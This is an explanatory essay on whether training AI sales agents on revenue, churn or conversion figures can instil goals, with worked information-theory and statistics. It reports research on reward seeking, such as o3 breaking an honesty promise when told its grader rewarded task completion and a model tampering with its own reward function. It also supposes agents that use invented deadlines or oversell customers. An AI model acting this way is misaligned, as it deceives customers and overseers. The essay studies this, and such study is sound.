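# Can sparse, delayed and noisy business outcomes shape an AI system's goals?

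## What does it mean for a business result to shape an AI system's goals?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, such as reading messages, looking things up, operating software and replying. A company can tell its agent what to do, and can also train it on results. To do that, the company scores the agent's past work with a number the business cares about and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The number could be revenue, conversion (the share of contacts that end in a purchase) or churn (the share of customers who leave). An outcome signal is a number of this kind, observed after a delay and used as a reward. Nobody has settled whether outcome signals can give an agent a goal it did not already have.

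Suppose a company sells a subscription online and uses one agent for both sales and support. The agent holds 100,000 conversations a quarter, and 1.5% of them, or 1,500, end in a purchase. The company checks for churn 90 days after each conversation and totals its revenue only when the quarter closes. The 1.5% rate is realistic, since *SalesLoop* (Chenyu Zhang, 2026) reports roughly that figure for sales leads at a maker of new-energy vehicles, where a training system waits 30 days to see whether a lead converts and updates its model monthly. That model ranks leads for human salespeople and doesn't talk to customers, so only the proportions carry over to this example.

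| Number | When it arrives | How much of it per quarter | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Up to 30 days after the conversation | 100,000 yes-or-no results, about 1,500 of them yes | Promotions, season, price, follow-up by human staff |
| Churn | 90 days after the conversation | One yes-or-no result per customer | Product faults, price rises, rivals' offers |
| Revenue | After the quarter closes | One figure | All of the above, and everything else the company does |

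The other causes in the last column are as much of a problem as the delay. Chenyu Zhang points out that a lead converts partly because it was promising and partly because a salesperson spent time on it, and that the Chinese New Year promotions alone can shift the number of incoming leads by 40–60%. Delay makes the causes harder to separate. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) simulates a produce wholesaler whose customers shrink their orders weeks after receiving short deliveries. Similarly, a support agent that brushes off a customer in January may cause that customer to leave in April, by which time the price has also gone up.

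### From text prediction to reward

This company receives a model that has already had most of its training. In pretraining, the model learned to predict large amounts of text, and presumably picked up how salespeople talk and what a quarterly target is. Instruction tuning then used examples and human preferences to train it to follow requests and behave as an assistant. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model acts, something scores the result, and a training rule changes the model's weights based on the score.

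*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey by Chenchen Zhang (2026), describes how this last stage has changed. In 2022–2023, developers scored single replies of around 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Later they rewarded correct final answers to problems in mathematics and code. Now they also train agents over 10 to more than 100 turns, often with one score at the end. The sales agent is one of these agents, except that its score comes from a market.

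The usual training rule is a policy gradient, which makes the actions of better-scored episodes more likely and those of worse-scored episodes less likely. An episode is one complete run of the agent, here one conversation. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the group-based version as the dominant paradigm for training on automatically checkable rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set that version out for mathematics problems. For a starting situation *q*, the model produces *G* episodes, and each receives a reward *r*. The rule first works out each episode's advantage, meaning how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

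$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training then moves the model's weights, θ, a small step in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

The term $\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})$ is the probability the model gives to token *t* of episode *i*, given everything before it, and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the episode. The gradient of its logarithm is the change in weights that would make that token more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) describes a response as gaining "only insofar as it is better than its peers". Full versions also limit the size of each update,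 and many add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage.

*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers to each question. Suppose a group likewise contains 64 conversations, and one ends in a purchase and earns a reward of 1 while the other 63 earn 0. The successful conversation then has an advantage of about +7.9, and each of the others has about −0.13. $A_i$ has no token index, so the greeting, the wrong delivery date the agent gave halfway through and the discount that persuaded the customer all receive the same +7.9. Chenchen Zhang gives the reverse case, in which one bad tool call at turn 3 lowers the credit given to dozens of correct actions after it.

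The method can still work because training averages over many episodes. Greetings turn up in conversations with and without a sale, so the upward and downward pushes on them roughly cancel. Anything more common in conversations with a sale gets a net push upward, whether it caused the sales or only accompanied them. Telling these apart is the credit assignment problem.

A model can attempt the same mathematics problem 64 times, but a company can't rerun a conversation with a customer. It has to compare different customers with each other, much as *SalesLoop* treats a whole training batch as one group. Part of the "advantage" then comes from differences between the customers rather than from what the model did.

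### Skill, habit and goal

This update can change the agent in several different ways. The agent may get better at something without any change in its goals. For example, it may have made mistakes in the ordering software that led customers to give up, and after training it places orders correctly.

Training may instead make the system do something more often that it already did sometimes. If 5% of its conversations mentioned the annual plan before training, and those conversations led to more sales, the share might rise to 60% afterward. *DeepSeekMath* reports early evidence of this kind of change. Reinforcement learning made the model's majority-vote answer across several attempts more accurate, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was right. The paper inferred that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and suggested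 that the narrow choice of training questions might be one reason. The result concerns one small model from 2024, so it illustrates the distinction but does not settle what today's training can do.

A learned goal is a tendency to bring about a result that persists when no instruction asks for it, or when an instruction forbids it. An agent with a habit of mentioning the annual plan can look identical to one with a goal of making sales until the company drops the annual plan. The agent with only the habit then has no particular reason to find a substitute, while the agent with the goal moves on to the monthly plan, accessories or an invented deadline. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known case from games in which developers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right.

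Much of what looks like ambition in a deployed agent is an instructed goal, a result it pursues because its current prompt or task specifies it. If the company adds "your target this month is 600 upgrades" to the sales agent's prompt, the agent will probably start pushing upgrades that day, without any outcome training. It should stop when the company deletes the line. If it continues, or if the company tells it never to sell to people who call to cancel and it still pitches upgrades to those callers, it has a learned goal. That goal may still predate the outcome training. To attribute it to training on revenue or conversions, the company would have to show that the reference model lacked it.

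### Why "trained on revenue" does not entail "wants revenue"

These distinctions matter because we can't assume that an agent wants whatever its developers rewarded. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued against a general form of that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He disputed the belief that reinforcement learning naturally produces "reward optimizers", agents that reliably choose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He limited his argument to policy-gradient methods like the one above.

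He argues that a reward in training strengthens the processing that was active when the system earned it. If someone presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin, the robot's network is processing trash, bins and arm movements when it earns the reward, so the update strengthens that processing. The update can't strengthen button-seeking if nothing in the network was aiming at the button. Similarly, the sales agent's tokens before a purchase were mostly about a customer's router and a delivery date, so the update makes those tokens more likely. Revenue enters the formula only as a number that scales the update.

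Turner argues that selecting for reward equally selects for everything that reliably accompanies it. This answers the objection that whatever survives training must be aiming at high reward, because training selects for it. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet humans do not generally try to maximise it. At the example company, purchases go along with clear answers, discounts, false urgency and customers who had already decided to buy. An agent disposed toward any of the first three could earn the same reward.

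Language models weaken part of this argument. In 2022 Turner doubted that an agent early in training would have any thoughts about reward to reinforce. He withdraws that point in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, because a pretrained model already knows what reward is. This seems to matter even more for revenue. A model trained on sales manuals may well reason during a conversation that making the sale would help the company's quarterly results. If the customer then buys, the update strengthens that reasoning along with the rest of what the model did in the conversation.

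Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce an agent that pursues the reward signal itself. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But a forum question, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, reports the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. One reader of Turner's later essay thinks OpenAI's o3 does not want reward as such but does in some sense want to "solve the task", and that its idea of the task is closer to what earned reward than to what people meant.

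That middle line is the most relevant to business. A sales agent could come to pursue purchases, or something close to purchases, in situations where the company would rather it did not. Few people worry that it will break into the accounts and type in a larger revenue figure. Turner's argument shows that training on revenue does not guarantee that an agent will come to pursue purchases, but it does not rule this out.

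### Three positions

The first position is that outcomes can instil goals. A small but consistent link between behaviour and reward adds up over enough episodes, and an agent that tracks the rewarded result will do well in more situations than one with a fixed set of habits. The best recent support comes from Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took copies of o3 saved during a reinforcement-learning run without safety training and fine-tuned them on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores the model, and what it rewards. Then they gave the model a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A copy from late in the run broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded task completion, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were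 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader therefore grew during training, which is hard to explain if earlier stages fix everything. Applying this result to quarterly revenue is a large extrapolation, though, because an automated grader of coding tasks gives a far cleaner signal than a market does.

An opposing view is that pretraining and instruction tuning shape a system's goals more than business results do. When the first churn figure arrives, the model already has a settled manner, a set of strategies and some idea of what a good sales assistant does. A policy gradient can only reinforce behaviour the model produces, and a penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps it close to its original behaviour. On this view, training on 1,500 purchases a quarter, many of them due to the season or the price, mostly changes how often the agent uses strategies it already had. If the agent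 pursues revenue, that is probably because of its prompt and the idea of a salesperson it learned from text. The view is strongest when there is little outcome training and the signal is poor. Its defenders still need to explain how much outcome training would make it false, since the o3 run evidently changed something.

The third position is that real outcomes are too slow and too few to teach a system much, but that this doesn't leave its goals to be set by the earlier stages. A company that cannot wait 90 days to measure churn will use a proxy metric, a quicker and more frequent measure that stands in for the outcome, such as customer ratings, resolved tickets or a model's guess at whether the conversation will lead to a sale. It can have 100,000 such scores by the end of the quarter without waiting for a single renewal. Even Chenyu Zhang's system, which trains on real conversions, uses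 something similar, since it gives a higher reward for fast purchases on the theory that speed indicates intent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy observe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they want only as a means to it. Closing a ticket is a means to satisfying a customer, which is a means to revenue. An agent trained on the ticket count may learn just to close tickets. Bansal and colleagues found a version of this in their simulated wholesaler, where training on daily proxies raised the proxy scores and lowered the 90-day result.

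The positions can overlap. Pretraining could supply the strategies and proxies could select among them, while the company uses the real outcome only to decide which proxies to keep. The disagreement is over where the information that shaped a given tendency came from.

### What hangs on the answer

Researchers already study companies run largely by AI agents. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), for example, an agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs a simulated online merchant for a year, buying stock and bargaining with suppliers. Suppose the agents in a real company of this kind drift until, after a year, they are selling annual contracts to people who plainly need one month, though nobody told them to.

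If outcome training has given the model a goal of increasing sales, the model may pursue that goal in other jobs, even where nobody measures sales, and a new prompt will not reliably stop it. If the model has only learned a habit suited to its old situation, the habit may do little harm elsewhere. We cannot tell from the record of past behaviour which of the two it has learned. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a forum post on how training selects among possible motivations, argues more generally that models that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently in deployment, depending on their motivations.

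The drift may also occur without any change to the model's weights. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a "lineage" of agents, which can be successive versions of one agent configuration, in which unrewarded versions leave no copies. Managers who keep whichever prompt sold most last quarter are selecting in the same way. A firm needs deliberate tests to tell this selection apart from a goal the model has learned. If it wrongly blames the model, it could pay for a new one, leave its bonus scheme and dashboard unchanged, and see the same annual contracts return within the year.

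## How much can a revenue, churn or conversion figure reveal about an agent's behaviour?

The three positions disagree partly about how much a quarter's results depend on what the agent did, which we can estimate.

The usual unit is the bit, the amount of information in one fair coin toss. A result that everyone expected contains less. If an episode succeeds with probability *p* and earns a yes-or-no reward, the reward contains on average

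$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This peaks at 1 bit when *p* is one half and falls toward zero as success becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible.

Supervised training shows the model the right answer, which supplies $-\log_2 p$ bits, where *p* is the probability the model had given that answer. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1 in 100,000, showing it that word supplies about 16.6 bits. Telling it only whether its own guess was right supplies about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost always wrong.

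Almost all of the sales agent's conversations also end without a purchase. At a conversion rate of 1.5%, a reward that records only whether the customer bought provides at most about 0.11 bits per conversation, while seeing a reply that wins the sale would provide about 6.1 bits. The company could train the agent to imitate the conversations that ended in a purchase, but it takes about 67 conversations to get one, which reduces the gain to about 0.09 bits per conversation held.

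### Counts from real training runs

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), written by John Schulman, estimates that policy-gradient training learns roughly one bit per episode when a single reward arrives at the end. The argument starts from the form of the update:

$$G = S \cdot \mathrm{Adv}, \qquad S = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$$

Here τ is the episode, Adv is its advantage, and *S* is the gradient that makes the episode more likely. *S* may have billions of components, but the training program can compute all of them without knowing the reward. Only the advantage depends on the reward function *R*, so the information that the update carries about *R* cannot exceed the information in the advantage:

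$$I(G;R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

If the advantage can take *B* distinct values, the limit is $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of the model's size. The company could compute *S* for the sales agent as soon as the customer hangs up, and the conversion record adds one number thirty days later. If the agent never makes a sale, the advantage never varies, so the agent learns nothing from the update.

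Schulman calculates the total number of bits for two training runs on mathematics. One used about 10,000 problems from a dataset called MATH, with 32 attempts at each, for 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The other produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, from 5.3 million episodes, or about 5.3 million bits.

If reinforcement learning supplies so little information, a small change to the model should be able to store all of it. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones called an adapter. The smallest adapter, at rank 1, had about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and matched full fine-tuning on the mathematics tasks. In supervised training on larger datasets, small adapters fell behind full fine-tuning once the data exceeded their capacity.

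This fits the one-bit estimate but is only a weak test of it. According to an earlier result that Schulman cites, networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, so the rank-1 adapter could hold about 6 million bits. It could have matched full fine-tuning even if the true amount of information were ten times his estimate.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, rose from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. The reinforcement learning run made three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, for a total of 90,000 episodes, close to the sales agent's 100,000 conversations a quarter. Morris and colleagues suspect that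 Qwen had met similar problems in pretraining, so the training may have done little more than bring out an ability the model already had.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) report similar evidence beyond mathematics in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained models by reinforcement learning on programming, general knowledge and database queries as well. They then trained a second model, with very few adjustable numbers, to reproduce what the first had learned. The second model's changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible, and it kept 84–97% of the performance. A short description of the final change was enough to preserve most of the performance, though finding it took a larger adapter and a full training run.

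### Is one bit per episode too little?

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, thinks learning from a single final result is a terrible way to learn. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he describes it as "sucking supervision through a straw", since a minute or more of work produces only one number as feedback. Patel gives the example of a founder who finds out after ten years whether her business succeeded. She has learned a great deal by then, but very little of it from that one result.

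In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning supply per token. He estimates that pretraining supplies up to 16 bits per token early on and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning episode of more than 10,000 tokens yields at most one bit, which is less than 0.0001 bits per token. On tasks that take a million tokens, the figure drops below one millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning supplies 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of computing than pretraining.

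The example company is probably limited by its number of customers and the length of the quarter, though, rather than by computing, since it can generate as many tokens as it likes. For a business outcome, the number of bits per quarter therefore matters more than the number per token. Ord relays a version of this concern from Steve Newman, who asks what happens when developers train models on month-long projects and get one bit a month.

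Thinking Machines says the estimate of one bit per episode may apply only to policy gradients, since other methods train an agent to predict what it will observe and could learn much more from the same episode. For example, a customer who says "I'd buy it if I could cancel in the summer" has told the agent something useful, whether or not a sale follows. An agent trained with a policy gradient on conversions would learn from that remark only through whether the customer buys, while Patel's founder would have used it directly.

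Companies can also vary the size of the reward instead of only recording success or failure. A 32-bit reward could in theory carry 32 bits of information, but Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. The gain is even smaller in the sales example, because only 1.5% of conversations end in a purchase. If the company sold four plans in equal numbers and gave a different reward for each, every purchase would supply two more bits, but the maximum information per conversation would rise only from 0.11 to 0.14 bits.

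A better reply is that these few bits are more useful than most. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that reinforcement learning works much better than its small number of bits would lead one to expect, with strong gains in as few as ten training steps. It proposes that pretraining supplies a lot of information about predicting text, most of it irrelevant to any one task, while every bit of reward concerns success at the task. This would also explain why training a model to imitate its own successful attempts usually does worse than a policy gradient, even though imitation gets a signal from every token. The essay's explanation requires the desired behaviour to be only a few bits away from what the model already does. Reinforcement learning could not teach a model English from nothing, but it needs only about ten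 bits to select one of a thousand sales approaches that the model already knows.

A purchase is a yes or a no, like the grade on a mathematics problem, but much of what decides it happens outside the conversation. The essay assumes a perfectly specified reward and treats the single bit as "all signal", which is nearly right for a mathematics problem, where what the model wrote determines whether the answer is correct. Morris and colleagues likewise say that the reward separates useful features of an answer from useless ones, and that repeated sampling strengthens the separation.

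### Conversions at the example company

From here on, all inputs are assumptions unless credited to a source. With 100,000 conversations a quarter and a ceiling of 0.11 bits each, the conversion records contain at most about 11,000 bits. At that rate, the company would need seven years to match Schulman's total for the MATH run. But 11,000 bits is over fifty times the size of the 26-byte update that improved the Qwen model, so the ceiling alone does not rule out substantial learning.

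Most of those bits, however, are about things other than the agent, such as which customers had already made up their minds and who saw the promotion. The relevant quantity is how much the outcome depends on the agent's behaviour. *Policy Information Capacity* defines a measure of this kind, the mutual information between an agent's parameters and the return it earns in an episode, and proposes it as a way to gauge how hard a task is.

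A simpler version will do for the sales agent. Let it use two sales styles at random in equal numbers, one converting at 1.6% and the other at 1.5%. The information that one outcome carries about the style is

$$I = H(0.0155) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[H(0.016)+H(0.015)\right] \approx 0.000012 \text{ bits}$$

Over 100,000 conversations this adds up to about 1.2 bits, roughly a ten-thousandth of the ceiling. That total is slightly too high, because the conversations partly repeat each other's evidence. The question of which style is better has two possible answers, so answering it can't provide more than one bit. If the company knows that the styles differ by 0.1 percentage points and wants to know only which is ahead, a quarter of results supplies about two-thirds of a bit.

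Two-thirds of a bit is more useful than it sounds. Under these ideal conditions, the style that sold more during the quarter would really be the better one about 90% of the time. But a company that wants ordinary statistical confidence has to wait longer. To detect the difference with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a real effect) at 5% significance (a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none), it needs this many conversations per style:

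$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_A-p_B)^2} \approx 240{,}000$$

The two styles together require 480,000 conversations, or nearly five quarters of data. Policy gradient methods update the weights without testing for statistical significance, so the updates will be based on much weaker evidence than this, some of it misleading.

Assuming an even split also overstates how much the results reveal. If only 5% of conversations mention the annual plan, and mentioning it raises conversion by the same 0.1 points, a quarter's results carry about 0.2 bits about that habit. An agent has hundreds of such habits that all vary at once.

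Large effects take far fewer conversations to detect, because the number required falls with the square of the difference. Suppose the agent discovers that an invented deadline doubles conversion from 1.5% to 3%. About 1,500 conversations with the deadline and 1,500 without it would be enough to detect this, and the company has that many every three days. Conversion data is therefore poor at picking out small improvements in manner, but it can reward a drastic tactic, whether or not the tactic is honest. How much the agent can learn from outcome training depends heavily on whether it ever tries something that drastic.

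### How noisy are real sales?

Data from real customers can show whether the example is too pessimistic. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 field experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on online advertising. The experiments randomised who saw the ads and tracked individual purchases online and in shops, so few companies have better data on their own effect on sales.

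The standard deviation of sales per person was typically ten times the mean. The ratio is about eight for the 1.5% conversion rate in the example, so conversion there is, if anything, slightly less noisy than the sales data.

The paper works through a representative retail campaign. The average person spends $7 during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. The ads cost 14 cents a person, and with a 50% margin they have to raise sales by 35 cents a person to earn a 25% return. To find out how visible that would be, Lewis and Rao use two statistics, where Δ is the effect, σ the standard deviation and *N* the number of people in each group:

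$$R^2 = \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)^2 = 0.0000054 \qquad\qquad t = \sqrt{\frac{N}{2}}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}$$

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in sales that the ads explain, which is about five parts in a million for a successful campaign. The difference between the two sales styles in the example explains about 16 parts in a million. The *t* statistic measures the size of an effect relative to chance variation. In an ad experiment with 200,000 people, it averages 1.04, and the advertiser would fail to detect an effect 74% of the time. With two million people it averages 3.30, which is usually enough to detect the effect.

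That only establishes whether the ads had any effect. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign with a 50% return from one that broke even. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the median confidence interval for the return is more than 100 percentage points wide, and an informative experiment can easily require over 10 million person-weeks of data.

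The problem is worse without randomisation, because advertisers choose whom to target and those people often buy more anyway. Lewis and Rao describe an ad that breaks even by converting one viewer in 6,000. They calculate that a 10% higher baseline among the targeted viewers would produce a gap 600 times the ad's true effect, but this is correct only if "10%" means ten percentage points. On a baseline of 1.5%, a rate 10% higher is a gap of 0.15 points, which is nine times the ad's effect and still larger than the 0.1 points between the two sales styles. An agent that uses its warmer style with customers who already seem keen would make that style look effective even if it did nothing.

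A sales conversation lasts longer than a banner ad and may do far more to change someone's mind, and the experiments did become more precise when the advertiser spent more per person. The campaigns also date from 2007–2011, and Lewis and Rao warn that their results may not hold for small firms or new products. Their data best supports the estimate of the noise level, because the noise comes from the customers and not from the ads. An agent with a stronger effect than the ads would be detectable sooner.

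### Churn and company revenue

The table applies the same test (80% power, 5% significance) to each of the company's numbers. It assumes that 5% of customers leave within 90 days and, generously, that every churn result comes from a different customer.

| Number | Assumed effect of changing the agent | Results needed per version | Time to test both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | From 1.5% to 1.6% | 240,000 conversations | About 5 quarters |
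| Churn, same proportional effect | From 5% to 4.67% | 65,000 customers | 1.3 quarters, plus 90 days |
| Churn, smaller effect | From 5% to 4.95% | 3 million customers | About 15 years |
| Company revenue | Up 1%, against 5% unexplained variation | 390 quarters | About 195 years |

Each churn result can carry more information than a conversion result, up to about 0.29 bits, because leaving is more common than buying. The company therefore needs fewer results to detect the same proportional change. But changing the agent probably has a smaller proportional effect on churn, because a purchase soon follows a conversation, while a cancellation comes after three months of product faults, price rises and rival offers. If the change shifts churn by only 1% of its level, the company needs millions of customers to detect it.

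The yes-or-no outcome closest to churn in Lewis and Rao's data is whether a person opened an account at a financial firm. To distinguish a 10% return from none, the median retail experiment would have had to be 61 times larger, and the median account experiment 1,241 times larger. But only about one person in a thousand opened an account, so the account experiments exaggerate the difficulty of detecting an effect on churn at a company that loses one customer in twenty.

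Revenue is much the worst of the three. The formula for each version of the agent is

$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \times \left(\frac{5\%}{1\%}\right)^2 \approx 390 \text{ quarters}$$

The 5% is the quarterly variation left after adjusting for the season and the company's normal growth. The 1% effect is small because most of a subscription firm's revenue comes from existing customers, so even a good quarter of new sales changes the total only a little. One revenue figure provides about 0.007 bits of information about whether the new version is better. If the new version raised revenue by 5%, the comparison would need only 16 quarters of data for each version, but collecting that data would still take eight years.

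Company revenue is largely a sum of individual purchases, but comparing it across quarters reveals much less about a sales style than comparing purchases under two styles in the same week. Customers in the same week face the same price and promotion under both styles, so these cancel out. A comparison between quarters also includes the effects of everything else that changed. Having more customers averages out the luck of individual purchases, but not the effect of a price rise, which applies to everyone at once.

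The company could instead run both versions of the agent at the same time and compare the revenue from each group of customers. Lewis and Rao used this design, but individual purchases vary so much that small effects are hard to detect. In one campaign they tracked for 105 days, a little over a quarter, sales averaged about $126 a person with a standard deviation of $490. With that much variation, detecting a 1% effect takes about 2.4 million customers per version, or 12 years at 100,000 customers a quarter split between the two versions. Subscription payments probably vary less than purchases at a large retailer, so the wait might be shorter.

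## What do delay, noise and a single final score do to learning?

The limits described so far come from the data, so they apply to any learning method. Business results pose further problems for policy gradients because they arrive late, depend partly on luck and reduce a whole conversation to one number.

### Delay

Suppose the sales agent offers a customer a discount in January, and the company finds out in April that she has stayed. If the company kept training the model in the meantime, for example on conversions, a newer version now has to learn from the January conversation. The update formula assumes that the current model produced the episodes. Engineers call episodes from an older version stale.

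Say the January model offered the discount in half of its conversations and the April model offers it in a tenth. The January records then contain five times as many discounts as the April model's own conversations would. The usual correction, importance weighting, multiplies each episode's contribution to the update by

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}$$

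This ratio is the probability that the current model would produce the episode, divided by the probability that the old model would. Conversations with a discount get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and those without one get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

The weights vary widely in long conversations because each weight is a product over every token the agent wrote. If the current model makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, the weight is about 145, and if it makes each 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.007. A handful of conversations can then dominate the update. If the weights are log-normal and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, 100,000 stale conversations are only as informative as about 1,800 fresh ones.

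AI developers face a milder form of this problem in asynchronous training, where some computers generate episodes while others update the model. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that stale episodes can produce large weights, which make the gradient estimate more variable. The standard remedy is to cap the weights, which *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces back to at least 2008. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) lists several versions, including capping the weight of each token and ignoring the most extreme tokens. Capping makes the update steadier but biased, because the reweighted episodes no longer represent what the current model would do.

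*GAC* (2026) measured how much delay hurts learning on reasoning problems. With episodes 16 updates old, existing methods left an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model 4–5 percentage points below the 53.8% it reached with fresh episodes. At 32 updates, the ordinary group-based rule (GRPO) collapsed. The paper's correction removes the part of each update that keeps pointing in the same direction as earlier ones. With this correction, the model reached 53.7% at a lag of 16 updates.

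These lags are measured in updates, so a company can partly control its lag by choosing how often to update. A 90-day churn result is three updates old if the example company updates its model monthly, but 90 updates old if it updates daily. That is nearly three times the lag at which the uncorrected runs collapsed, although daily updates might be smaller. The company could also freeze the model until the results come in, which avoids stale episodes but allows only about four updates a year. Some systems store each episode until its result arrives, but the episode is just as stale when the model learns from it.

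None of this corrects for changes in the market. The full probability of a conversation includes the probabilities of what the customer said and whether she stayed. These terms cancel out of the weight only if customers in April behave as they did in January. If a rival halved its price in March, the terms no longer cancel, and nobody knows their new values. The company can estimate what today's model would have earned in January, but not what it will earn in May, which is what the company wants to know.

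### Noise

In the earlier example, the warmer sales style converts 1.6% of conversations and the other style converts 1.5%. If the company knows the 1.5% rate exactly and uses it as the baseline, each conversation in the warmer style pushes the model toward or away from that style by the reward minus 0.015. The average push is Δ = 0.001, but each push is either +0.985 with a sale or −0.015 without one, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.12.

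After *n* conversations, the real effect has pushed the model by about *n*Δ. Luck has moved it by about σ√*n*, because independent pieces of luck partly cancel. The real effect is larger once

$$n\Delta > \sigma\sqrt{n} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad n > \left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15{,}000$$

In this example *n*Δ is simply the number of extra purchases that the style produced.

| Conversations in the warmer style | Extra purchases from the style | Typical effect of luck, in purchases |
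|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | ±4 |
| 15,000 | 15 | ±15 |
| 100,000 | 100 | ±39 |

At 15,000 conversations, the total push still points the wrong way about one time in six. That threshold is also optimistic, because a real agent alternates between styles and has to learn both rates from its own results. With an even split, the threshold is four times as high, at about 61,000 conversations, or more than half a quarter's conversations. The same calculation gives the 480,000 conversations needed for a conventional statistical test, which has the stricter requirement that the effect be 2.8 times the noise.

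A policy gradient starts changing the model before there are enough conversations to overcome the noise. With small updates, the early mistakes can cancel before they change the model much. If the updates are larger, a run of bad luck may make a useful habit so rare that the agent hardly ever tries it again and gets no chance to correct the error. A penalty for diverging from the reference model helps, but it also holds back changes that the outcomes justify. In the earlier example, it takes only about 400 conversations to detect the effect of the invented deadline through the noise.

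The group-based rule can make luck count for more. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that with yes-or-no rewards, the advantage of each success is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{failures in the group}}{\text{successes in the group}}}$$

If the earlier group of 64 conversations had four purchases instead of one, each would get about 3.9 instead of 7.9. The single purchase gets 7.9 whether the agent earned it or the customer had already decided to buy.

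Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also make a model overconfident. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random events. Models trained with the group-based rule became highly overconfident, while two other policy gradient methods produced well-calibrated models. Suppose an event happens 90% of the time and the model's forecasts cluster around 90%. When the event happens, slightly higher forecasts earn slightly more. When it doesn't, they lose a lot more, and this large but rare penalty should balance the small, common gains. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty and the gains the same size, so the more common gains outweigh the penalty and the forecasts drift toward 100%.

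### Experiments with noisy rewards

In his Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) tested how chance in the scoring affects learning. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in three ways on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. The first rewarded answers for being close to the correct number. The second treated the correct number as a probability and tossed a weighted coin, so if the correct number was 60, there was a 60% chance that it would be replaced by 100 and a 40% chance that it would be replaced by 0. The third rewarded only the format of the answer.

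| What the reward depended on | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|
| The true number | 0.75 |
| A coin toss weighted by the true number | About 0.65 (standard deviation 0.025) |
| Format only | About 0.675 |

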